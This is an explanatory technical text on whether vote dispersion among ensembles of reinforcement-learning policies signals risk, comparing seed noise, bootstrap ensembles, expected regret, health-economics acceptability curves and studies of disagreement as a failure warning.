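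Suppose the analyst trains five policies on each of four draws, and A gets 5, 4, 4 and 1 votes. Policies trained on the same draw disagree in 30% of pairs, and policies trained on different draws disagree in 48%. Two independent votes, each with probability q of going to A, disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single vote. Halving the two percentages therefore gives a variance of 0.15 from seed noise and 0.24 in total, so seed noise accounts for about 60% of the variation in votes. Nar and colleagues report no such test, although training five seeds for each of their 20 draws would take only about 100 minutes per village at the speed they give.

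*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) applied a nested design to classifiers. For three of the four tasks, Jain and Bates made 25 copies of the data with different random weights on the examples, then trained 25 networks with different seeds on each copy. For ImageNet, the largest dataset, they used 10 copies and 10 networks per copy. The seeds contributed more uncertainty than the data in every task.

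| Task | Training examples | Uncertainty from reweighting the data, relative to seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 |

These networks predict labels, so the ratios may not carry over to policies. Q-learning could be noisier, because each network's training targets depend on its own estimates.

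In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a policy's preferred action changes during training. In two Q-learning programs trained on Atari games, a single training step changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one program and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many steps it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. The changes continued when the training data stayed fixed. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at each step after the score had levelled off. Most switches were between actions that were not equivalent, and switches were rarer when the best action had a larger lead in Q-value.

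Schaul and colleagues compared successive versions of one network. Their figures suggest that stopping training one step earlier could change some votes, but they don't measure how much two separately trained policies would differ. Churn may be lower in Q-Ising, whose networks are much smaller, since it was lower in shallower networks. But the gaps between Q-values in the villages are small, which makes switches more likely.

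A longer record also helps distinguish parameter uncertainty from seed noise. Jain and Bates proved that, in a correctly specified model, parameter uncertainty falls in proportion to the amount of data. Seed noise need not fall, and in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained sets of networks to make predictions from tables of data and found that separately trained networks still disagreed as the training data and the networks grew. If the votes in a state stay scattered as the record gets longer, seed noise is a likely cause.

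### Bootstrap and random-seed ensembles

The usual alternatives to posterior draws are the *bootstrap* ensemble, whose members learn from resampled or reweighted data, and the random-seed (or *deep*) ensemble, whose members differ only in the seed. The table compares what we can learn from their votes. Seed noise adds to the disagreement in all four kinds of ensemble unless the analyst fixes the seed.

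| Ensemble | What differs between members | What disagreement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior draws as simulators | All model parameters | Errors in the form of the model |
| Posterior draws as features (Q-Ising) | The forecasts in the state | Luck in the recorded rewards and much of the uncertainty about treatment effects |
| Bootstrap | The weight of each recorded outcome | Outcomes that never occurred in the record |
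| Random seeds | Initial weights and data order | Most of the uncertainty from limited data |

For a simple model with plenty of data, the bootstrap is a good substitute for the posterior. Jain and Bates fitted a two-parameter logistic regression to 100 bootstrap copies of a dataset, and the results looked almost the same as 100 posterior draws. They also proved that the two methods give the same parameter uncertainty in the limit of infinite data, if the model is correct. With little data, they can differ sharply. If all 4 recorded visits to C succeeded, every resampled copy has a 100% success rate for C, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about it. If all success rates were considered equally plausible before the visits, the posterior has a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

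Random-seed ensembles mostly measure seed noise. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) found that the spread of such an ensemble on taxi data matched the variance due to training but was smaller than the total variance. Jain and Bates found a similar match on their four tasks, but because seeds produced most of the uncertainty there, they consider the ensemble a good approximation to the total uncertainty. The part the ensemble misses matters more to the planner, because training more policies and averaging them can remove seed noise, but only more data can show how residents of C respond to a visit.

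Bootstrapping also works directly on policies. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) trains an ensemble of language models as policies and gives each observed reward a random whole-number weight for each member. The weights average 1, and about 37% of them are zero, so each policy's training leaves out some outcomes and counts others several times. Choosing a member at random then approximates Thompson sampling. Q-Ising's training could use similar weights, so that chance variation in the recorded rewards would affect the votes. Each weight would probably have to apply to a run of consecutive periods, because adoption in one period depends on the period before.

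Votes should count equally when the policies are trained on exact posterior draws, because more plausible parameter values are drawn more often. Members of other ensembles may need unequal weights. In *Bayesian Ensemble for Sequential Decision-Making*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) update the weights as new rewards come in. A planner with a fixed record could do this only after the campaign had started, because no new rewards arrive before then.

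### The number of policies

Even in the ideal case, a vote share is an estimate from a small sample. If the true share is v, the standard error with P independent policies is √(v(1 − v)/P). The table shows a choice between two actions when the true shares are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Policies | Standard error of the share | Wrong action wins outright | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 17% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 13% | 12% |
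| 50 | 0.07 | 6% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2% | 1% |

Nar and colleagues write that 10 to 20 draws give stable policies in practice, but they report no test. Their claim is reasonable for lopsided votes but not for close ones. With a true share of 0.9, the wrong action would win among 10 policies about once in 7,000 times. With a true share of 0.6, two separate ensembles of 20 policies would pick opposite winners 19% of the time. The majority is therefore least stable in the states where the votes are supposed to serve as a warning.

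Small ensembles also tend to underestimate disagreement. An action that is best under 10% of draws has a 12% chance of getting no votes from 20 policies, and a 35% chance of getting none from 10. With P policies and k actions that have substantial support, vote entropy is too low by roughly (k − 1)/(2P) on average. For three actions, that is 0.05 nats with 20 policies and 0.10 with 10.

These figures assume independent draws, but successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other. If the votes of any two policies have a correlation of 0.1, 20 policies are only as informative as about 7 independent ones. Taking draws far apart in the chain reduces this correlation.

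A larger ensemble need not take much more time or memory. Menet and colleagues let 16 policies share most of one network, which took 7.7% more running time and 16.8% more memory than a single policy. However, errors in the shared part affect all the policies. Adding policies to Q-Ising would make its vote shares more precise, but they would still mix seed noise with parameter uncertainty.

### Ties between actions

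Nar and colleagues argue that the ensemble can reveal when the data do not determine the adoption parameters, because "Bellman optimality provides unique policies for each trained agent". Bellman optimality refers to the recursion that defines the optimal Q-values. Under standard conditions those Q-values are unique, but the optimal policy may not be. Guo and colleagues show that a policy is optimal exactly when it picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state, so if A and B tie for the highest value, a policy can pick either one and still be optimal.

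When actions tie, their shares of the vote depend on how the program breaks the tie. If it takes the first action on the list, A gets every vote, and if it chooses at random, A gets about half. Guo and colleagues get a unique answer by counting an action as best only if the tie-breaking rule would select it. Lin and colleagues get a unique policy by penalising departures from a reference policy. Their optimal policy chooses at random, giving tied actions probabilities in the same proportion as the reference policy does.

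A neural network's outputs are unlikely to tie exactly, but training error can split the votes when two Q-values are close. Suppose A's true Q-value is 0.002 higher than B's, and training error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.005. About 34% of the policies will then vote for B, even if they all use the same draw. If A leads by 0.020, almost none will. The scattered votes late in a village campaign may therefore come from communities whose Q-values are too close for training to separate.

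## Do scattered votes mean danger, or that the choice hardly matters?

Scattered votes can mean that a wrong choice would be harmful, or that the options are about equally good. An analyst can't tell which from the votes alone. Nar and colleagues give both interpretations. They advise caution where they introduce the ensemble, but in the caption to their plot of one village's votes, they attribute the dispersion to "near-equivalence of strategies". A planner should hesitate under the first interpretation but can pick any of the leading options under the second.

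Scattered votes are ambiguous because a vote shows which action a policy ranks first, but not by how much. The planner needs the Q-values behind the votes to tell whether the disagreement means danger or a choice that hardly matters.

### Expected regret

Under a posterior draw θ, the regret of an action is the gap between its Q-value and the highest Q-value available in that state. It is zero if the action is the best one under that draw. *Expected regret* is the average of this gap over the draws:

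R(a) = E[ max over b of Q_θ(s, b) ] − E[ Q_θ(s, a) ]

The first term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest average Q-value always has the lowest expected regret. That lowest value is the *expected value of perfect information*:

EVPI = E[ max Q ] − max E[ Q ]

The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from learning the true parameters before choosing, so a planner should never pay more than this for a study that would inform only this decision.

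Expected regret is also a product of two factors:

R(a) = (share of draws in which a is not best) × (average loss from a in those draws)

If every policy is optimal under its own draw, the votes give the first factor. They contain no information about the second.

Suppose 20 such policies choose between A and B. Ten draws favour A by 0.01 and ten favour B by 0.01. Whichever action the planner picks, it is wrong in half the draws and loses 0.01 in each, so the expected regret is 0.005. If the differences are 10 instead of 0.01, the vote is still ten to ten but the expected regret is 5.

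The majority can also pick the worse action. Suppose that A is better by 1 in 60% of the draws and B is better by 10 in the other 40%. A wins the vote, but its expected regret is 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for B. The planner should choose B, and perfect information would then be worth 0.6.

A lopsided vote may hide an even larger loss. Suppose that A beats B by 1 under 19 of 20 draws and loses to B by 1,000 under the remaining draw. A wins the vote 19 to 1, but its average advantage over B is (19 − 1,000)/20, or about −49.

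| What the draws favour | Votes for A and B | Expected regret of A | Expected regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A by 0.01, half B by 0.01 | 10, 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Half A by 10, half B by 10 | 10, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% A by 1, 40% B by 10 | 12, 8 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 95% A by 1, 5% B by 1,000 | 19, 1 | 50 | 0.95 |

A warning based on vote dispersion would flag the first row, where almost nothing is at stake, and pass the last one.

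In the villages, a split vote may well be as harmless as in the first row. An expected regret of 0.005 equals about one adopter for one period in an average village. Differences of 10 can't occur, because the reward never exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.8, which limits any Q-value to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

### When scatter does follow the stakes

Vote dispersion is a better guide if the Q-values are equally uncertain in every state. If the difference in Q-value between A and B is normally distributed across the draws with standard deviation σ, the vote share determines the expected regret of the better action up to a factor of σ.

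| Vote share of the top action | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 σ |
| 60% | 0.29 σ |
| 75% | 0.15 σ |
| 90% | 0.05 σ |
| 95% | 0.02 σ |

If σ is the same everywhere, more scattered votes always mean a higher expected regret, so the planner can rank the states by their votes. If σ varies, that ranking can be badly wrong. The expected regret is 0.004 for an even vote with σ = 0.01, but 0.21, about 50 times as much, for a vote of 95% to 5% with σ = 10. Because a bell curve is symmetric, the majority always favours the action with the higher average. The majority favours the action with the lower average only when the differences are skewed, as when a few draws predict a very large loss.

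During a village campaign, σ probably changes. The draws' forecasts diverge as adoption spreads, which raises σ. Meanwhile, the best communities fill up and the remaining options become more alike, which brings the average Q-values closer together. Both changes scatter the votes, but only the rise in σ necessarily makes the choice matter more.

Nar and colleagues link the split votes to a critical threshold as well as to near-equivalence, and both explanations can be true at once. Suppose the planner should leave a community once enough of its households have adopted, and half the draws put that switching point at 50% while the other half put it at 60%. At 55% adoption, the votes split evenly. Each policy is close to its own switching point, where staying and leaving have equal value, so the two options are nearly equivalent under every draw.

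Even with the votes fixed at ten to ten, the loss from a mistake depends on how fast the two values separate on either side of the switching point. If the difference between them grows by 0.002 for each percentage point of adoption, every draw puts its size at 0.01 when adoption is at 55%, and the expected regret is 0.005. If leaving too early would let adoption die out, the difference might grow by 0.04 per point, and the expected regret would be 0.1, equivalent to about 22 adopters for one period in an average village.

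### Averaging instead of voting

An obvious alternative to voting is to average each action's Q-values over the draws and take the action with the highest average, since that action has the lowest expected regret. Averaging can also find a compromise that voting misses. Suppose A is worth 10 under half the draws and 0 under the rest, B is worth 0 under the first half and 10 under the rest, and C is worth 9 under all of them. A and B get ten votes each and C gets none, because C is never the best action. But C's average is 9, compared with 5 for A and for B, and its expected regret is only 1.

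Researchers have long used this kind of averaging for decision-makers who can't observe their situation fully. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot in a corridor with three identical doors. When its sensor detects a door, the robot still doesn't know which door it is facing, so it keeps a probability for every position. A simple rule is to act as if the most likely position were the true one. The QMDP rule instead averages the Q-values:

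π(b) = the action a that maximises Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability of position s, and Q(s, a) is the Q-value action a would have if the robot could always see where it was. Posterior draws can replace positions, each with equal weight. If 60% of the draws favour A by 1 and 40% favour B by 10, a majority vote chooses A and QMDP chooses B.

QMDP will not take actions to gather information because, as Spaan explains, its averaged Q-values are correct only if all uncertainty about the state disappears after the next action. In one of the classic problems Spaan lists, an operator must decide when to stop a machine and inspect it. Inspection can show whether the machine needs maintenance, but QMDP assigns no value to that information. A pause without inspection would get the same Q-value if it cost as much. Inspection would also get no votes under any assumed condition, because an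 operator who already knew the machine's condition would never stop it just to look.

For the same reason, Q-values can understate the loss from lasting uncertainty. Suppose five months remain, and each month A is better by 1 under half the draws and B is better by 1 under the other half. Each action's Q-value is calculated as if the planner will choose correctly in the other four months, so the Q-values differ by only 1 under each draw, and the expected regret of the first choice is 0.5. A planner who never learns which action is better and always chooses A would lose 2.5 on average. Expected regret computed from Q-values therefore covers only one decision, and the planner has to add up these losses over the campaign.

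One way to avoid the problem is to look for a single policy that does well on average over the draws, without knowing which draw is true. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, do this for problems with a limited number of states. They sample models from the posterior, compute the current policy's value in each, and adjust the policy to raise the average. They repeat this with fresh samples until the policy stops improving. The resulting policy may choose at random between actions, because a fixed choice is not always best on average.

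Valdettaro and Faisal tested the method on random problems with five states and five actions. Their datasets contained between 1 and 10 observations of every action in every state, and they generated 250 problems for each dataset size. With few observations, their policy performed better in the true problem than a policy trained on the most likely model or on the average model. The advantage shrank as the data grew, and with plenty of data the average-model policy was sometimes slightly better. They did not test majority voting, but their results support using expected value when data are scarce, which is also when votes are likely to scatter.

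They also applied the method to hospital records of patients with sepsis, using 752 states and 25 treatments. The results depended heavily on the prior. With one prior, the posterior made the effects of treatment look almost random. With another, which allowed only outcomes seen in the records, plus death, the new policy's expected survival was significantly higher than that of a policy trained on the most likely model. These survival rates are the model's predictions, not patients' outcomes, and averaging over draws can't correct for a poor posterior.

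### Experiments with voting Q-learners

Voting has sometimes worked better than averaging. Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, compared the two on a pole-balancing task, in which a program pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The ensembles combined networks trained from different random seeds, and some also mixed four-layer and ten-layer networks.

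The training data came from random pushes, which let the pole fall after about six steps. Hans made 50 datasets at each of three sizes (25, 50 and 100 episodes) and counted a policy as successful if it balanced the pole for 3,000 steps.

| Policy | Successes in 50, 25 episodes | 50 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One four-layer network | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| 20 four-layer networks, voting | 34 | 37 | 48 |
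| 20 four-layer networks, averaging | 34 | 35 | 50 |
| 20 networks of each type, voting | 39 | 45 | 50 |
| 20 networks of each type, averaging | 33 | 40 | 44 |

Voting and averaging Q-values both did much better than a single network. They were about equally good for ensembles of four-layer networks, but voting did better in all 12 comparisons for ensembles that mixed network types. Hans suggests two reasons. Networks of different types may produce Q-values on different scales, which would give one type more influence on the average. A single very bad network can also dominate an average, but it gets only one vote.

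The lopsided vote illustrates the second reason. If 19 networks put A ahead of B by 1 and a network whose training failed puts A behind by 1,000, averaging picks B, while voting correctly picks A. But if the −1,000 comes from a posterior draw, it may reflect a real 5% risk of disaster, which voting ignores. Voting is therefore safer when extreme Q-values come from training errors, and averaging is better when they come from plausible parameter values.

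An analyst can check what caused an extreme Q-value by training again on the same draw with a new seed. The value should stay extreme if the draw caused it, and should usually disappear if a failed run did. Knowing the possible range also helps to identify errors. Hans found that networks with unlimited outputs soon gave Q-values above the highest plausible value, which is the largest reward divided by one minus the discount factor. In a separate test on pole balancing, scaling the training targets raised the number of successful policies from 3 to 23 of 50 single policies, and also limiting the output range raised it to 37. In the villages, any Q-value outside the range from 0 to 5 must be an error, so the analyst could discard it before averaging.

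Averaging still needs more draws than voting when the large losses are rare. The average of −49 depends entirely on one of the 20 draws. If the posterior probability of the disaster is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 draws includes it, and A would then come out ahead both by vote and on average.

Scattered votes can also come from a few bad policies rather than a difficult state. Hans measured how often each of 1,000 policies, in ensembles of 20 four-layer networks, agreed with the majority of its ensemble. Most agreed often, but a considerable number disagreed in at least 30% of decisions, and a few disagreed more than half the time. Only 11 agreed at least 99% of the time. If the same policies dissent in every state, the analyst should retrain or remove them before treating any remaining disagreement as a warning about particular states.

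Even the policy that agreed with the majority most often did worse than the full ensemble. With 100 training episodes, it succeeded on 45 of the 50 datasets, while voting among all 20 policies succeeded on 48. Hans concludes that voting suppresses bad policies and also lets the better ones correct each other's occasional mistakes.

Hans also summarises a 2008 comparison by Wiering and van Hasselt of four ways to combine policies, in which majority voting and Boltzmann multiplication worked best. Boltzmann multiplication turns each learner's preferences into probabilities, with higher probabilities for better actions, then multiplies the learners' probabilities for each action. If the probabilities are proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is a constant, the product depends on the sum of the learners' values of Q/τ. The method then amounts to averaging Q-values after putting them on a comparable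 scale, so these results don't show that voting is better than averaging in general.

### Acceptability curves in health economics

Health economists have debated the same issue for decades, because their most common chart of uncertainty is a plot of vote shares. To compare treatments, they convert health into money and subtract the cost:

net monetary benefit = E × λ − C

Here E is the effect, often in years of healthy life, C is the cost, and λ is how much a health system will pay for one unit of effect. A treatment that adds 0.1 healthy years and costs $3,000 more than the alternative has a net benefit of $2,000 if λ is $50,000, and −$1,000 if λ is $20,000.

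The effects and costs are uncertain, so analysts draw many sets of parameter values and compute each treatment's net benefit under every draw. A *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve* shows the share of draws in which a treatment has the highest net benefit, over a range of values of λ. At a given λ, this share is the treatment's vote share in an ensemble of ideal policies, one per draw. Van Hout introduced the curve, according to OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve*. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reports that it has become the most widely used method of presenting uncertainty in the field.

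Acceptability curves replaced the practice of reporting the extra cost per unit of extra effect, with a confidence interval. This ratio is hard to interpret when the draws disagree about the direction of the effect. A treatment that costs $10,000 more and adds half a year has a ratio of $20,000 per year. A treatment that saves $10,000 and takes away half a year has the same ratio, but the first is attractive when λ is high and the second when λ is low. The ratio also becomes enormous when the effect is close to zero. An acceptability curve avoids these problems because it shows the share of draws in which a treatment is better at a given λ. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, defend the curves because they address the decision problem directly. The curves also have a natural Bayesian interpretation as the probability that a treatment is cost-effective given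 the data. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* illustrates this with a trial of treatments for an irregular heartbeat.

The main objection is that the curves leave out the size of the gains and losses. *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2007) points out that very different distributions of cost and effect can produce the same curve. For example, multiplying the extra cost and the extra effect in every draw by 100 makes every difference in net benefit 100 times larger but changes none of their signs, so the curve stays the same.

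A second objection is that the probability of being best should not determine the choice at all. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argues that a health system should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. If weak evidence favors a new treatment, keeping the old one until the difference becomes significant means giving patients the treatment that is probably worse on average. In Claxton's view, uncertainty matters for a separate decision about whether to pay for more research. The argument applies when someone must choose now among the available options, and a planner who can hand the decision to a better-informed person has one more option.

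*Decision curve analysis* extends the argument to models that predict patients' risks. Requiring a statistically significant gain in net benefit could mean sampling millions of patients and delaying the use of better models. The article compares choosing between models to a statistician choosing between two bus routes, who should take the bus that seems better on the available data and can collect more data on bus times for the next trip.

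Claxton also co-wrote a defence of the curves, and the two positions are compatible. In that defence, Fenwick and colleagues proposed adding a *frontier*, which marks the treatment with the highest expected net benefit at each value of λ. The frontier need not follow the highest curve. If 60% of the draws favour A by $1,000 and 40% favour B by $10,000, A has the higher curve but the frontier follows B. A reader can then take the choice from the frontier and see from the curve how likely that choice is to be wrong.

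An analyst can also plot *expected loss curves*, which show the expected regret of each treatment. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* presents them next to acceptability curves and a plot of expected benefit. In the same example, the expected loss is $4,000 for A and $600 for B. The treatment on the frontier always has the lowest curve, and the height of that curve is the expected value of perfect information. The chart therefore shows which treatment to choose and the most that further research could be worth per patient.

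People who dislike risk may still want uncertainty to affect the choice itself. According to *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, a risk-neutral decision-maker uses uncertainty only to decide whether more research is needed, while a risk-averse one may wait for more data before changing established practice. Suppose a new treatment gains 4 under 60% of the draws and loses 4 under the other 40%. Its average gain is 0.8, so a risk-neutral decision-maker adopts it. Someone who counts every loss double calculates 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8 and keeps the old treatment. Both need to know the size of the losses, which a 60–40 vote does not show.

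### Regret in the network study

Nar and colleagues' plot of the votes in one village resembles an acceptability curve, with time in place of λ. They could add a counterpart to the expected loss curve without more training, because each of the 20 policies already has a Q-value for every community. For each policy, they would subtract its Q-value for the majority's choice from its highest Q-value, then average the differences across policies. A low average when votes are split would support the explanation that the strategies are nearly equivalent, while a high average would support caution.

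Seed noise would inflate this estimate. Suppose A and B are equally good under every draw, and training error in the difference between their Q-values has a standard deviation of 0.005. The true expected regret is zero, but the estimate would average about 0.002, because each policy's highest Q-value tends to be one that training error has raised. That is less than half an adopter for one period in an average village, so the planner could still see that the split hardly matters. Training several seeds for each draw and averaging their Q-values before computing the regret would reduce the error.

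A low estimated regret in Q-Ising would be weaker evidence of safety than a low expected loss is in health economics. Health economists recompute the net benefit of every treatment under each draw, so the expected loss directly reflects uncertainty about treatment effects. In Q-Ising, chance variation in the recorded rewards shifts every policy's Q-values in the same way, so the estimated regret would leave it out, as the votes do.

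## Does disagreement predict poor performance on new cases?

No one, including Nar and colleagues, appears to have tested whether disagreement among policies trained on posterior draws predicts poor decisions. *Backward Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) describes a related method for choosing medical treatments in several stages. The method uses a posterior distribution over decision rules to measure how uncertain each patient's recommendation is, and the paper reports no discernible loss of predictive accuracy from doing so. However, overall accuracy doesn't show whether the uncertain recommendations are wrong more often.

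Experiments with other kinds of ensemble suggest that disagreement can predict errors moderately well a step or two ahead on cases similar to the training data. It is much less reliable over longer periods and in unfamiliar conditions. In one December 2026 experiment, disagreement fell when a change in the environment nearly tripled the errors. Most of these studies measured the spread of values or predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about votes.

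### How to score a warning

Disagreement is a useful warning if it tends to be higher for bad decisions than for good ones. The table gives an invented example with 20 policies and three actions. The value lost is the gap in value between the best action and the majority's choice, and a decision counts as bad if that gap is more than 0.03.

| Votes | Vote entropy (nats) | Value lost | Bad decision? |
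|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 5 | 1.08 | 0.040 | yes |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.69 | 0.010 | no |
| 16, 4, 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 | yes |
| 18, 2, 0 | 0.33 | 0.002 | no |
| 19, 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.005 | no |

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Useless scores give 0.5 and perfect scores give 1. The example has two bad decisions and three good ones, which make six pairs of one bad and one good decision. Vote entropy is higher for the bad decision in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

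*Rank correlation* takes the size of the loss into account. It compares the ranking of the decisions by vote entropy with their ranking by value lost. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the example it is 0.6.

*Error capture* is the share of bad decisions that a reviewer finds by checking a fixed fraction of all decisions, starting with the highest scores. A reviewer with time to check two of the five decisions would check the first two rows and find one of the two bad decisions, but miss the one that lost the most. The error capture is therefore 50%.

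Even a warning with an AUROC of 0.80 produces mostly false alarms when bad decisions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are bad, and the scores of good and bad decisions follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 20% of the good decisions would catch about 64% of the bad ones. The planner would get 222 warnings, and only 32 would be correct.

An AUROC also applies only to the outcome used to calculate it. In *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026), measures of disagreement in robot policies had median AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74 for identifying keyframes, the important moments in a task. Those figures don't show whether disagreement predicts that the robot will fail.

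### Lava in unfamiliar levels

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles on game levels that the programs had not seen in training. Their first game was a five-by-five grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, stepping on the lava gave a reward of −1, and the game ended with no reward after 50 steps. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping on lava as a catastrophe. In a harder version, the program could see only three by three cells at a time and uncovered the map as it moved.

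Kenton and colleagues trained nine Q-networks from different random seeds. After training on 1,000 grids, a single network still stepped on lava in new ones. Averaging the nine networks' Q-values significantly reduced these catastrophes, even with very few training grids. In one example, a single network gave its highest Q-value to stepping left into the lava, but the average of all nine was highest for a safe move. They also trained a classifier to recognise and block fatal moves. It reduced catastrophes further in some cases, but with more than 100 training grids, agents using it solved fewer grids than a single network without it, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

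The grid experiment shows that an ensemble can choose better actions than one of its members, but not that disagreement predicts the ensemble's own mistakes, which it must do to serve as a warning to a planner. Kenton and colleagues tested whether it does in CoinRun, a platform game in which a player runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained five policies from different random seeds on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policy directly and learns a value function, which estimates the future reward from the current state.

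In CoinRun, taking a majority vote of the five policies led to about as many catastrophes as using a single policy, and so did averaging their preferences before choosing an action. With only 10 training levels, both methods did slightly better than a single policy.

The five value functions still contained useful information. Kenton and colleagues calculated a warning score from their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

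U = αμ + βσ

The weights α and β set how much the score depends on the average value and how much on disagreement. The score was then tested on one episode in each of 1,000 new levels to see how well it predicted that the player would fall into lava. With 10 training levels, including the standard deviation in the score improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or with more training levels.

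A warning one step ahead probably comes too late in this game, because the fatal decision is usually a jump, and once in mid-air the player can't avoid landing in the lava a few steps later. In a savings campaign, an equally late warning would come just before adoption fell, months after the adviser had visited the wrong group. Kenton and colleagues also measured disagreement about values, and five policies can disagree about the value of a state while all choosing to jump.

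### Crashes and failed robot tasks

Disagreement gave an earlier warning in a driving simulator. Filos, Tigas and colleagues trained models to imitate recorded drives in one simulated town, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns that were not in the recordings (*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, 2020). Two earlier imitation methods that had succeeded on almost all of the standard driving tasks completed only 8% and 20% of the roundabout runs.

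Each of their models learned from a different resample of the recordings and estimated how likely the expert would be to follow a proposed path. Filos and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the logarithm of this likelihood:

u(y) = variance over models k of ln q_k(y | x)

Here x is the scene, y is the proposed path and q_k is the likelihood under model k. If three models give log-likelihoods of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9, the variance is 0.007, whereas log-likelihoods of −2, −9 and −4 have a variance of 8.7. The first model gives the path the same score in both cases, so a driver that used only this model would treat them the same.

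Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They conclude that the variance was useful for detecting crashes and that the likelihood from a single model was not. They plot the comparison but give no detection or false-alarm rates in the main text, so it is hard to judge how useful the warning would be on the road.

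A newer method, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, predicts robot failures without an ensemble. It applies to policies that generate a short sequence of movements by random sampling, and it combines two signals: how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how widely the sampled movements vary. They set the alarm thresholds using a few successful runs, so the method needs no examples of failure.

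In five simulated and real environments, the combination predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. It also better distinguished real failures from unfamiliar situations that the robot could handle. However, the scatter came from one policy's random choices. A policy that has learned two good ways around an obstacle will produce scattered movements even if it can get past the obstacle reliably. Römer and colleagues' results therefore support using scattered actions as part of a warning, but they don't show that disagreement between separately trained policies would work as well.

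### World models in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Two studies from 2026 give more precise figures. Both examined *world models*, which predict how an action will change a situation so that a robot can compare plans before moving. The researchers compared the disagreement among each ensemble's predictions with the prediction errors.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) used a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors on resampled data. All three used the same fixed image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. To measure errors in physical units, they trained another program to read the block's position from those numbers.

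Disagreement predicted error well one step ahead in familiar conditions. Across 9,400 predictions, its rank correlation with the error in the block's position, calculated separately at each step, was 0.56. Its AUROC for identifying the worst quarter of errors at each step was 0.80. Some of this relation arose because the block is harder to predict when it moves a lot, but the correlation was still 0.41 among predictions with similar movement.

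The correlation fell when the predictors used their own output as input for the next step. By the fifteenth step it was 0.22, and the AUROC had fallen from 0.77 to 0.62. A planner that compares long plans has to rely on these multi-step predictions.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the environment partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change. The predictors used the last three real frames to predict one step ahead.

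| Change | Physical error, relative to no change | Disagreement, relative to no change |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | no real change | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. A disagreement threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. The shove couldn't be predicted from the inputs, but two steps later, when the inputs showed the displaced block, disagreement was still 26% below its normal level. Disagreement rose most when the lighting changed, which didn't affect the block's movement.

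Khan and Šiljak attribute the failure to a weakness shared by all three predictors, none of which used the block's past movement. Their ensemble was small, and each predictor was trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model. Better training could change the false-alarm rates, but it probably wouldn't make disagreement rise on a slippery floor, because the published model also ignored the block's past movement.

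In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar situations using a simulated running robot. Five predictors with different random seeds shared a fixed image encoder. In situations typical of a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68. In situations produced by random behaviour, it was 0.03, with a 95% interval that included zero. Vakalis then varied the starting situations and planned actions separately, and found that disagreement became less informative as either moved away from the training data.

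Khan and Šiljak found a similar weakness when they gave their predictors unfamiliar actions. After ten steps, the error was 2.6 times as large as with familiar actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. A warning would be most useful in unfamiliar situations, but disagreement was least informative there in both studies.

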